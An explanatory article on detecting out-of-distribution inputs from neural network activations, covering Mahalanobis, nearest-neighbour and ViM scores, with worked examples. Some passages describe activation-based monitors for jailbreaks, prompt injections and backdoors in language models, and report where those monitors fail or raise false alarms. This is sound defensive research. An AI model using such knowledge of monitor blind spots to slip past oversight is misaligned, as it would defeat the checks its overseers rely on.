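# Detecting out-of-distribution and anomalous inputs from a neural network's internal representations

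## Activations, anomalies and three senses of convergence

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than a model's training data. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the term to 2017 and gives the example of a food classifier that should reject a user's selfie. An ordinary classifier will instead label the selfie as some dish, often with high confidence, because it can only choose among the classes it has. One remedy is to examine the numbers the network computes before it produces an output. Inputs that resemble the training data tend to produce similar patterns in these numbers, and a detector can measure how far a new input departs from those patterns. Security researchers use the same idea to detect inputs designed to make a model misbehave.

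### One image and one prompt

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes in numbers and outputs other numbers. The numbers a layer outputs for one input are its activations. *Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) uses a version of AlexNet, an early image classifier. Its first layer takes in a photograph's pixels and applies 96 filters, which respond to simple patterns such as edges, at every position of a 55-by-55 grid, producing 290,400 activations. The fifth layer has 256 filters on a 13-by-13 grid and produces 43,264 activations. The sixth and seventh layers have no grid and produce 4,096 activations each. The eighth produces 1,000 scores, one per class, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

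The 4,096 activations of the seventh layer can be used as coordinates, which makes the photograph a point in a 4,096-dimensional space called the layer's feature space. Other photographs are other points in this space, and the distance between them can be measured. Every layer has its own feature space. Work on image classifiers mostly uses that of the penultimate layer (here the seventh), after which the network only computes a weighted sum for each class.

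A language model first splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and carries a separate list of numbers for each token up through the layers. In Llama-3-8B, a 2024 model from Meta with 32 layers, each list has 4,096 entries. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, keep only the list for the last token, from which the model predicts what comes next. Each layer adds a correction to the list it receives:

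h(ℓ+1) = h(ℓ) + f(h(ℓ))

Here h(ℓ) is the list at layer ℓ and f is what that layer computes. The lists all have the same length, so the prompt produces a sequence of 33 points (counting the one before the first layer), and each point can be subtracted from the next. This isn't possible in AlexNet, because its layers differ in size. The model computes all 33 points before it writes any of its reply, so a monitor that reads them can still stop the reply.

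### Why inputs of one class cluster

Training adjusts a network to lower its loss, a number that is small when the correct class gets nearly all the probability. The loss can go on falling long after the network classifies every training image correctly, since a right answer given 99.9% probability costs less than one given 90%. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what this late stretch of training does to the penultimate layer, on seven image datasets and three network designs. The activations of each class shrank towards their class mean until the variation within a class was negligible. They named the process neural collapse. In symbols, if h is the activation of a training image and μ_c the mean of its class c, then

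Σ_W = average of (h − μ_c)(h − μ_c)ᵀ → 0

where the average runs over all images and all classes.

The class means meanwhile settle at equal distances from the overall centre and at equal angles to one another, as far apart as possible. With ten classes, the cosine between any two means tends to −1/9, an angle of about 96 degrees. By then the network in effect assigns each input to the class with the nearest mean.

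Theory also gives a reason for this clustering. The last step is a weighted sum, and the ideal scores are the same for every cat picture, so differences between the activations of cat pictures do nothing to improve the scores. *Heads collapse, features stay* (2025) notes that the collapsed arrangement is provably optimal for standard supervised training objectives. The proofs usually concern idealised models, though. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) points out that practical networks come closer to collapse in their deepest features than in their intermediate ones, but don't reach it exactly even there. The remaining spread is useful for detection because it provides a unit for measuring how far an input is from a cluster. The larger worry is that the loss covers only the training classes. It doesn't determine where a picture of something else will land, so a detector that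 relies on clustering has to assume that the picture will land outside the clusters.

### Clustering, settling and agreeing

Researchers use "convergence" for three phenomena, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

This kind of clustering involves many inputs at one layer of one model, and distance-based detectors depend on it. The best known uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from a mean in units of the data's spread in each direction. Methods for cleaning poisoned training data also depend on clustering, but they look for a suspicious second group inside what should be a single class.

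Layerwise convergence concerns a single input as it passes through the layers of a single model. In *Tracing Representation Progression*, Jiang, Zhou and Zhu (2024) compared each picture's representation at every layer of a small image transformer with its final representation, using cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions). On average, the similarity rose with depth. It levelled off in the higher layers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small pictures in ten classes, but kept rising throughout the network on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Jiang and colleagues also prove that the similarity must rise if training has led the network to move its representations along a shortest path. They acknowledge that real networks may meet this condition only roughly, so the similarity will not rise steadily for some inputs.

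The word "settling" describes language models only loosely. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) finds that in most of the pretrained models it examines, later layers change the representation less and less, but the first few layers and the final ones contribute far more than those in the middle. Runtime monitors for language models can work despite this unevenness. Min and colleagues compare the change at each layer with the changes that clean prompts produce at the same layer, so a large change at the final layer raises no alarm if clean prompts produce one too. They assume that an attack disrupts the model's usual processing and that the disruption appears as an abnormally large change at some layer.

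Cross-model agreement is the similarity between separately trained models' representations of the same input. Li and colleagues trained four copies of their network from different random starting weights. The copies were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%, but their learned features matched only partly. Some first-layer filters had a counterpart in another copy with a correlation close to 1, while for others the best match was around 0.3. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis is a conjecture that this kind of agreement increases as models become more capable. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) tested trained image networks on 17 OOD datasets. Early layers stayed closely aligned across networks, but deeper layers diverged, especially on images that were less like the training data.

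That result concerns whole datasets, but a detector has to judge single inputs. *Investigating the Effects of Fairness Interventions Using Pointwise Representational Similarity* (2023) provides a measure for single inputs. Its experiment used pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in random initialization, and perturbed a tenth of the test images. The perturbed images had lower similarity scores across the two networks than the unperturbed ones. Multi-model detectors build on this by flagging inputs that the models represent differently. *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026) notes a drawback of such measures, which is that every input has to pass through several models.

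Clustering and agreement differ in where they are strongest and when they appear. Classes grow tighter towards the last layers, where separately trained networks agree least. Neural collapse arrives late in training, whereas Kapoor and colleagues found that nearly all the eventual agreement between networks was in place after the first pass through the data. They attribute this early agreement more to shared image statistics and network design than to the finished solution of the task. Two models may well agree about an input at a layer where the classes hardly cluster.

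### What there is to catch

An input can differ from the training data in its appearance or in its subject. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with a driving system. Driving at night is a covariate shift, because the kinds of object are the same but the light is different. A bicycle is a semantic shift if the system has no class for it. The two call for different responses, since the system can still classify a car correctly at night but has no correct label for the bicycle. *COOkeD* (2025) accordingly counts only new classes as OOD and treats changes of appearance as in-distribution. In industrial inspection, however, the product is always the same and the goal is to detect changes in its appearance, such as surface defects. Yang and colleagues class this as anomaly detection too, so whether a detector should flag a change of appearance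 depends on the task.

Researchers also divide OOD inputs into "near" and "far". For a CIFAR-10 model, the benchmark *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) takes its near sets from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which show other objects such as bottles and apples. Its far sets contain digits, textures and scenes, which are generally easier to detect. The division depends on how distance is measured. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2026) sorted datasets by their distance in the feature space of CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. Photographs of house numbers, a far set in OpenOOD, fell into a middle group when CIFAR-10 was the in-distribution set and into the far group when Tiny ImageNet was.

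An unusual input may also come from the training distribution itself. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) notes that an outlier can belong to a low-density region of that distribution.

Backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections are attacks. A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Ordinary testing does not reveal it because the model behaves normally on clean inputs. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model do what its developers trained it to refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model has to process, such as an email, to override the user's task. An attacker needs access to the training process or to the model file that others download to plant a backdoor, but needs to control only the input for a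 jailbreak or prompt injection.

### Scoring a detector on ten inputs

A detector gives each input an anomaly score and flags those above a threshold. Suppose five normal inputs and five anomalies receive these scores:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | normal | normal | normal | anomaly | normal | anomaly | anomaly | normal | anomaly | anomaly |

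With a threshold of 6.5, the detector flags four inputs, three of which are anomalies. Recall, the share of anomalies flagged, is 3/5 or 60%. The false positive rate, the share of normal inputs flagged, is 1/5 or 20%. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 raises recall to 100% but doubles the false positive rate to 40%. At 8.5, the detector flags no normal inputs, and recall is 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Here, five anomalies and five normal inputs make 25 pairs. The anomaly that scores 4 outscores three normal inputs, those that score 6 and 7 outscore four each, and those that score 9 and 10 outscore all five. The anomaly therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 21/25 = 0.84. Guessing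 would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

Papers differ on which class they call "positive". Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as the positives, so a false positive is an anomaly that the detector classified as normal. The choice changes the false positive rate but not AUROC, so a reader comparing false positive rates across papers has to check which convention each one uses.

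A detector's false positive rate also depends on which normal inputs are counted. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested a language model prompted to judge other prompts. With one wording, it caught 93% of indirect prompt injections, and its false positive rate was 18.9% across all the harmless prompts in the test but 91.1% on harmless emails alone. Harmless prompts on dark subjects also cause false alarms. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) gives the example "What is Harry Potter's criminal history?"

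### Unusual is not the same as harmful

All of these measures depend on a decision about what counts as an anomaly, and an anomaly score by itself measures only unfamiliarity. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) describes a profile of the activations that Indian street scenes produce in image models. Turkish street scenes deviated from this profile more than held-out Indian scenes did. They had different vegetation, vehicles and road markings, but nothing harmful. An engineer moving a driving system from one country to the other would want to know about these differences, but investigating them would waste a security team's time.

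As a control for their jailbreak tests, Min and colleagues tried the opposite case, giving their monitor 100 harmful requests in plain words. On Llama-3-8B, it flagged 27% of these requests and 13% of clean prompts, with an AUROC of 0.65. On Alibaba's larger Qwen2.5-14B, it flagged 92% of the requests but also 22% of clean prompts. Llama-3 does process these requests differently from harmless ones. LLMScan, a detector that learns from labelled examples of attacks and probes the same model's internal computation, reached an AUROC of 0.99 on the same kind of request. Min and colleagues' monitor did poorly on Llama-3 because most of the harmful requests lie no further from the calibration data than a clean prompt might.

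## Measuring how far an input lies from the training data

A detector can rank inputs by their Mahalanobis distance from the training data in feature space. Unlike straight-line distance, which treats all directions alike, this measure accounts for the fact that a trained network's activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) built a detector on it in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, and other researchers have been modifying that detector ever since.

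### Building the detector

The detector works on a finished classifier and needs no retraining. An engineer runs the labelled training inputs through the network and saves the activations of one layer, usually the penultimate one. Write f(x) for the activations of input x, a list of D numbers. Averaging these lists over the inputs of class c gives the class mean μ_c. The engineer then subtracts from each input's activations the mean of its own class and measures how the differences vary:

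Σ = average of (f(x) − μ_c)(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

The result is a D-by-D table called the covariance matrix. Its diagonal contains the variance of each activation, and the other entries show how pairs of activations vary together. All classes share this matrix, which measures the within-class spread that shrinks towards zero during neural collapse.

A new input's squared distance to class c is

d_c(x)² = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

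and its anomaly score is the smallest of these distances over all classes. The smallest is the right one to take because an ordinary cat picture should lie close to the cats, however far it lies from the trucks.

One open-source implementation, pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.mahalanobis*, follows these steps with small differences. Its documentation gives the formula with a maximum over classes, but the code correctly takes the smallest distance. The code also sums the products in the covariance without dividing by the number of inputs, and it halves the final result, so its scores are far smaller than the formula's. This hardly changes the ranking of inputs or the AUROC, but a threshold copied from another implementation would not work.

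The distance has a direct link to probability. If the activations of class c follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in D dimensions) with mean μ_c and covariance Σ, the logarithm of the density at x is

log p_c(x) = −½ d_c(x)² − ½ log|Σ| − (D/2) log 2π

*How is BERT surprised?* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses this identity to score words at each layer of a language model. The last two terms are the same for every input and every class, so ranking inputs from largest to smallest distance also ranks them from lowest to highest density. If each class had its own covariance, log|Σ| would differ between classes and the two rankings could disagree.

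Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect Gaussian clusters. If the classes are Gaussian with one shared covariance, the probability of each class given the activations has exactly the form that a classifier's last layer computes. This is because the squared term in f(x) is the same for every class and cancels, leaving a weighted sum of the activations with weights μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹. But a network with this kind of last layer can also have clusters of other shapes, and in practice it does. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard test of normality on each class's activations and rejected it. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, add that a last layer compares directions, which makes classes spread outwards in different directions, and one shared covariance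 fits that arrangement badly. Lee and colleagues' better evidence is that they matched the accuracy of the network's own last layer by assigning each test image to the class with the nearest mean.

### Two points and an ellipse

Take a layer with only two activations and a single class with mean (0, 0). The first activation has a standard deviation of 2 and the second of 0.5, and they vary independently. Σ then has the variances 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For the point (3, 0),

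d = √(3²/4 + 0²/0.25) = √2.25 = 1.5

and for the point (0, 2),

d = √(0²/4 + 2²/0.25) = √16 = 4

The point (0, 2) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance than (3, 0), at 2 units rather than 3. But it is four standard deviations from the mean, while (3, 0) is only one and a half, so the Gaussian density at (0, 2) is about 970 times lower.

If we add a second class with mean (0, 3) and the same covariance, the score of the point (0, 2) falls from 4 to 2, its Mahalanobis distance from the new mean. The point (3, 0) is 6.2 from the new mean, so its score stays at 1.5.

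Points at the same Mahalanobis distance from a mean form an ellipse, here four times as wide as it is high. Dividing the first coordinate by 2 and the second by 0.5 turns the ellipse into a circle and moves the two points to (1.5, 0) and (0, 4), where ordinary distance gives the right answers. *ReMaD* (2026) describes the general form of this rescaling, called whitening. If the activations are correlated, the ellipse is tilted, and whitening rescales along its own axes, which are the eigenvectors of Σ. The variance along axis i is the eigenvalue λ_i. If the input lies l_i from the mean along that axis, then

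d² = l_1²/λ_1 + l_2²/λ_2 + … + l_D²/λ_D

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) points out that the Mahalanobis detector gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance. This weighting explains many of the detector's successes and failures.

### The 2018 detector and how its makers tuned it

The full detector of Lee and colleagues does more than measure one distance. It takes activations from the end of every block of layers, averages each filter's activations over the image so that one number per filter remains, and computes a separate Mahalanobis distance for each block. Before scoring, it also perturbs the input. It calculates how each pixel would have to change to bring the image closer to the nearest class mean, and shifts every pixel by a small amount ε in that direction:

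x̂ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d²)

This brings both normal and anomalous images closer to a mean, but in the experiments it made them easier to separate. Finally, a logistic regression (a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum) combines the distances from all the blocks into one score.

One experiment shows what each part contributed. It used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset as the anomalies. It also evaluated the network's highest class probability and ODIN, an earlier detector that rescales those probabilities and perturbs the input in a similar way.

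| Detector | Recall at a 5% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| with input perturbation | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| with all blocks combined | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The plain last-layer distance had recall 32 points lower than ODIN's. The additions closed this gap, but they needed tuning. Lee and colleagues chose ε and the weights of the logistic regression using 1,000 images from each pair of normal and anomalous datasets. The detector that caught 96.4% of the house numbers had therefore been tuned on examples of house numbers, which an engineer would not have if the anomalies were unknown in advance.

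Lee and colleagues saw this problem and also tuned the detector using adversarial images as a substitute. These are normal pictures changed slightly to mislead the classifier. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the substitution lowered recall on house numbers only from 90.8% to 89.6%. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, recall fell from 90.9% to 56.6% on the scene photographs of the LSUN dataset and from 91.9% to 41.9% on house numbers. Lee's method still outperformed ODIN, which reached 31.6% on LSUN with the same substitute. But the recall figures above 90% that made Lee's method famous are for kinds of anomalies that the tuning had covered.

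### Subtracting what all the classes share

Kamoi and Kobayashi investigated why the distance works even if the clusters aren't Gaussian, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, again with house numbers as the anomalies. They sorted its 512 axes by variance and computed the distance using only some of them. The first nine axes, with about 70% of the variance, gave an AUROC of 0.881, slightly less than ordinary distance. The other 503 gave 0.941, as good as all 512. The opposite was true for classification, where the first nine axes were enough for 94.1% accuracy and the rest reached only 20.5%.

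So the detector was relying on directions that the classifier hardly uses. CIFAR-10 pictures barely vary in those directions but pictures of house numbers do, and dividing by the tiny variance magnifies the difference. The detector didn't need class labels either. A single Gaussian fitted to all the training data, which Kamoi and Kobayashi call the marginal version, also scored 0.939.

House numbers are a far set. On near sets, the same low-variance directions make anomalies harder to detect. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports this for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 pictures as the anomalies. The two kinds of picture differed along the 120 axes with the most variance. They looked the same along the remaining axes, but those axes still added a large and noisy amount to every distance, and AUROC was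 only 0.75.

Their remedy is the relative Mahalanobis distance. It subtracts the squared distance to one Gaussian fitted to all the training data regardless of class, with mean μ_0 and covariance Σ_0:

relative score = min over c of d_c(x)² − d_0(x)²

Up to constants, this compares how well the input fits its best-matching class with how well it fits the training data as a whole. Whatever the classes have in common appears in both terms and cancels.

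Ren and colleagues demonstrate the effect with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. Two normal classes have means of −1 and +1 in the first dimension and 0 in all the others, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. The anomalies are centred on −3 and +3 in the first dimension and are otherwise distributed like the normal data. An anomaly typically lies 2 units, or eight standard deviations, from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to its squared distance. This difference is easy to detect in the first dimension alone. But the other 1,023 dimensions contribute about 1,023 to every input's squared distance, with a standard deviation of about 45, so the extra 64 is hard to distinguish from normal variation. These figures imply an AUROC of about 0.83, and the simulation gave 0.831. Subtracting the second distance removes the contribution of the 1,023 shared dimensions. Normal inputs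 then score around 0 and anomalies around 56, and the AUROC is 1.

Subtracting the distance from the overall Gaussian can discard useful evidence. Suppose an input is ordinary in the first dimension but lies 3 units out, or twelve standard deviations, in the five-hundredth. This adds 144 to both the plain squared distance and the distance from the overall Gaussian, so the relative score does not change. Kamoi and Kobayashi found this kind of evidence very useful for detecting house numbers. However, their marginal version, which uses only the term that Ren and colleagues subtract, fell to an AUROC of 0.529 with CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the anomalies. Which distance is better depends on whether the anomalies are near or far, and an engineer may not know that in advance.

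Ren and colleagues highlight their gains in genomics, which they describe as up to 15 AUROC points. The task was to recognise DNA from unfamiliar bacteria, using sequences of 250 letters and a network trained on ten known classes. Their detailed results are slightly better than 15 points. Replacing the plain distance with the relative distance raised AUROC from 0.531 to 0.690 for a network trained from scratch, and from 0.559 to 0.720 for one that was pre-trained and then fine-tuned on the task. However, the plain distance was close to guessing in both cases, and the network's highest class probability, which needs no extra computation, already reached 0.665 and 0.720. The plain distance also got worse with training. Its AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531 between 50,000 and 500,000 steps, while the network's accuracy on test data rose from 82.2% to 85.7%. The relative distance improved along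 with the accuracy and then held steady.

Outside genomics, the relative distance lost most of its advantage after fine-tuning. On requests to a chatbot, it raised AUROC from 0.755 to 0.920 for a pre-trained language model, but after fine-tuning the plain distance did slightly better, at 0.979 against 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish classes, which leaves little for the relative distance to subtract. Plain Mahalanobis distance still does poorly on the near sets of the OpenOOD benchmark, according to *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025). *MahaVar* (2026) instead scores an input by how much its distances to the various class means differ, since a familiar input should lie much closer to one mean than to the others.

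### Distance to the nearest neighbours

All these distances describe each class by a mean and an ellipse, but a nearest-neighbour score needs neither. Sun and colleagues scale the activations of the training images to unit length, store them, and measure the Euclidean distance from a new input's activations to each one. Without the scaling, the detector missed far more anomalies. The score is r_k, the distance to the k-th closest training image, with k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 1,000 for ImageNet.

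Suppose the normal data form a ring of radius 3 in two dimensions. The mean lies at the empty centre, so a Mahalanobis detector scores the centre 0, the most normal score possible, and every point on the ring 1.41. A nearest-neighbour detector correctly scores the centre as more anomalous than the ring, because the centre's nearest stored neighbour is 3 units away, while a point on the ring has neighbours right beside it. It would also handle a class that splits into two groups.

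The nearest-neighbour method assumes that normal inputs land where the stored data are dense. With n stored points in D dimensions, the density around an input is roughly proportional to k/(n · r_k^(D−1)), where r_k is the distance to the k-th nearest stored point, so a large r_k means a low density. (The exponent is D − 1 because scaling to unit length puts all the points on the surface of a sphere.) Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on r_k is the best possible rule under this estimate, provided that anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere outside the dense region. Real anomalies may not be spread so evenly, and a rare but normal input also has few neighbours. Researchers also disagree about whether distance or density is the right thing to measure.

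Sun and colleagues report the share of anomalies missed when the detector accepts 95% of normal images. Subtracting this share from 100% gives recall at a 5% false positive rate. With a network trained on CIFAR-10, recall averaged 70.9% for nearest neighbours and 62.1% for the Mahalanobis distance over five datasets far from the training data. The Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers, catching 90.8% compared with 72.0% for nearest neighbours, but nearest neighbours caught 52.2% of the scenes in the Places365 dataset compared with only 16.5% for the Mahalanobis distance.

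On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the Mahalanobis distance nearly failed, with 12.6% recall against 45.3% and an AUROC of 0.555 against 0.844. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the larger number of classes and the more complex data, which make the Gaussian assumption less plausible. That can't be the whole explanation, because Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, obtained average AUROCs of 0.866 and 0.960 with the same distance on different networks trained on ImageNet. Most of their anomalies were also different, but both teams used photographs of textures, and on those the distance reached 0.973 on one of Wang and colleagues' networks, against 0.850 for Sun and colleagues. The choice of network can evidently matter as much as the choice of score.

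### Distance from a flat subspace

Wang and colleagues instead assume that the activations of normal inputs lie close to a flat subspace with fewer dimensions than the feature space. In three dimensions, the activations might be points scattered over a tabletop, and the anomaly score would be a new point's height above the table, regardless of its position across it. The method first shifts the origin to a point that removes the constant terms from the last layer. It then takes the m directions in which the training activations extend furthest and measures the length of the part of a new input's activations that lies outside those directions, called the residual. Wang and colleagues set m to 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 activations and to 512 for smaller ones, and found that the results changed little over a wide range of values.

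The residual captures information that the class scores lack. A last layer with a thousand classes and 2,048 activations reduces each input to a thousand scores, so many changes to the activations leave every score unchanged. But the residual ignores class, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier note. An input midway between two clusters has a residual of zero if its activations lie in the subspace from which the residual is measured.

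ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, combines the residual with the logits, which are the raw class scores before the network turns them into probabilities. It multiplies the residual by a constant α and appends the result to the logits as the score of an imaginary extra class. The probability of that class is the anomaly score. α is the average of each training image's highest logit divided by the average residual of those images, which puts the imaginary class on the same scale as the real ones.

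Suppose a network has three classes with logits 8, 2 and 1, and α is 2. An input with a residual of 3 gets a virtual logit of 6, and the imaginary class receives

e⁶ / (e⁸ + e² + e¹ + e⁶) ≈ 0.12

With the same three logits and a residual of 5, the virtual logit is 10 and the anomaly score rises to 0.88. A less confident prediction would also raise the score, because smaller logits leave more probability for the extra class.

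On BiT, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, ViM's average AUROC over four anomaly sets was 0.909, compared with 0.866 for the Mahalanobis distance, 0.841 for the residual alone, and 0.836 for the best detector that used only logits or probabilities. The Mahalanobis figure is for the last layer, and including lower layers cut it to 0.56. The residual alone did very well on textures, at 0.977, but much worse on iNaturalist's photographs of plants and animals, at 0.768. Those photographs had the smallest average residual of the four sets, 4.65 against 8.16 for textures, and ViM ranked only third on them. On a transformer pre-trained on a much larger collection of images, ViM barely beat the Mahalanobis distance, 0.962 to 0.960.

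### When there are more dimensions than samples

The Mahalanobis distance divides by estimated variances, which are poor estimates when a layer has many activations and there are few inputs to fit them on. A covariance matrix for 2,048 activations contains about 2.1 million distinct numbers. For n inputs and D activations, the differences between the inputs and their mean span at most n − 1 directions, so if n is no larger than D, at least one direction has an estimated variance of zero. The matrix then has no inverse, and the distance is undefined.

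With only somewhat more samples than dimensions, the distance can be calculated but isn't reliable. *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices* (Ledoit and Wolf, 2004) shows that the largest estimated eigenvalues tend to be too large and the smallest too small. The distance gives the most weight to the directions with the smallest eigenvalues, where chance has made the estimated variance too low. New normal inputs vary more in those directions than the estimate implies, so they appear too far away.

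Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, compared the distances of training points and test points drawn from the same Gaussian. In theory, with D dimensions and n training points, the average squared distance is about D for the training points and D/(1 − D/n) for new ones. With 2,000 dimensions and 5,000 training points, these averages are 2,000 and 3,333, which correspond to distances of about 45 and 58. They found that an anomaly then had to lie more than 62 from the mean to stand out, while with 20,000 training points, 50 was enough. In a harder test, with 2,000 dimensions and 1,000 training points in each of two classes, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell to about 0.5, while a detector that compares an input's local density with that of its neighbours stayed above 0.8.

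Sharing one covariance matrix among all classes already partly helps, because the matrix can be estimated from the whole training set, which for CIFAR-10 means 50,000 images instead of 5,000 per class. Keeping only the diagonal of the matrix leaves D variances to estimate but ignores all correlations. Maciejewski and colleagues compared these choices on real networks and found that none was always best, and that ordinary Euclidean distance beat them all on some benchmarks.

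The usual remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimated covariance with a matrix that treats all directions alike:

Σ_shrunk = (1 − ρ) Σ + ρ v I

Here v is the average of the estimated eigenvalues, I is the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere), and ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Each eigenvalue λ becomes (1 − ρ)λ + ρv, so eigenvalues above the average shrink, those below it grow, and none can be zero.

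In the two-dimensional example, suppose the engineer has only two samples, (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The estimated variances are 4 and 0, so any point off the horizontal axis is infinitely far away. With ρ = 0.1, v is 2 and the variances become 3.8 and 0.2. The point (3, 0) now has a score of 1.54 and the point (0, 2) has a score of 4.47, close to the true values of 1.5 and 4. This match is partly luck, because the true variance in a direction in which the samples don't vary may not be close to a tenth of the average.

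Ledoit and Wolf derived a formula that estimates the best ρ from the samples themselves, so tuning it requires no anomalies. The best ρ is the expected squared error of the estimated covariance divided by its expected squared distance from the target vI, so less accurate estimates are shrunk more. *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features* (2020) applies the formula to anomaly detection with pre-trained networks, and *MM++* (2026), a detector that uses several layers, still relies on it.

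Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, show how much detection depends on the covariance estimate alone. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 activations per layer, to recognise types of user request from five examples of each. When they estimated the covariance from 60 examples, the AUROC for detecting requests of an unknown type was 0.850. The AUROC rose to 0.989 when they kept the same few-example training but estimated the covariance from 30,000 examples, so the activations already contained the information needed to detect these requests. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples.

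A developer with five examples per type of request doesn't have 400, let alone 30,000. Shrinkage with ρ fixed at 0.1 recovered much of the loss, raising AUROC from 0.851 to 0.944 in the main comparison. Ledoit and Wolf's formula did equally well, and keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix gave 0.939. Shrinkage helped most when there was little data. With three types of request, or 15 examples in all, it raised AUROC from 0.714 to 0.949. With 1,500 examples, about twice the number of dimensions, it made no difference. Even with shrinkage, the distance only matched methods that need less computation, such as a score computed from the logits alone, which reached 0.939 in the main comparison.

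*COMBOOD* (2026) notes that when shrinkage adds a large constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance becomes roughly proportional to ordinary distance, which defeats the purpose of using it. A very small constant, such as the 0.000001 that pytorch-ood adds, makes the matrix invertible but doesn't correct the small eigenvalues. *ReMaD* instead drops the low-variance directions entirely, on the grounds that they mostly magnify noise. Kamoi and Kobayashi, however, found in those directions nearly all the evidence that house-number images were out of distribution. They had 50,000 training images for 512 dimensions, enough to estimate even small variances well. With a few hundred samples, the same directions may contain little but estimation error.

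### Memory and computing cost

The scores also differ in how much storage and computation they need. The table assumes a network with 2,048 activations in the chosen layer, 1,000 classes with 1,000 training images each, and 4 bytes per number. The last column gives the number of multiplications needed to score one input after the network has computed its activations.

| Score | What it assumes about normal data | Memory | Multiplications |
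|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis | Each class is an ellipse, and all have the same shape | 25 MB | 6 million |
| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus one large ellipse around all the data | 42 MB | 10 million |
| Nearest neighbours, all images | Normal inputs land where stored points are dense | 8.2 GB | 2 billion |
| Nearest neighbours, 1% of images | The same, with a sample that still covers every dense region | 82 MB | 20 million |
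| Residual or ViM | Normal inputs lie near a flat subspace of 1,000 dimensions | 9 MB | 2 million |

The low multiplication count for the Mahalanobis distance depends on whitening the input once and then measuring ordinary distances to whitened class means. A program that multiplies by Σ⁻¹ separately for each class, as pytorch-ood's does, needs about 4 billion multiplications. This may help explain the times Sun and colleagues measured on ImageNet, where the Mahalanobis detector took 35.8 milliseconds per image and the nearest-neighbour detector took 10.3. Both times include the roughly 7 milliseconds the network itself takes. Input perturbation adds computation in any implementation, because the detector has to compute a gradient and then run the network again on the altered image.

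The main objection to nearest-neighbour methods is their memory use, which random sampling of the training images largely solves. With 1% of the images and k reduced from 1,000 to 10, recall on ImageNet was 45.7%, against 45.3% with all of them, and the extra time was too small to measure. The memory needed for the Mahalanobis distance grows with the square of the number of activations, not with the number of images. *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that estimating a covariance for 10,000 activations took a few minutes at most on a desktop processor, and that the time rose abruptly beyond that. The matrix alone would occupy 400 MB. The network in that work produced far more activations, so the detector had to reduce their number before fitting a Gaussian.

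## Choosing the network, the layers and the normalisation

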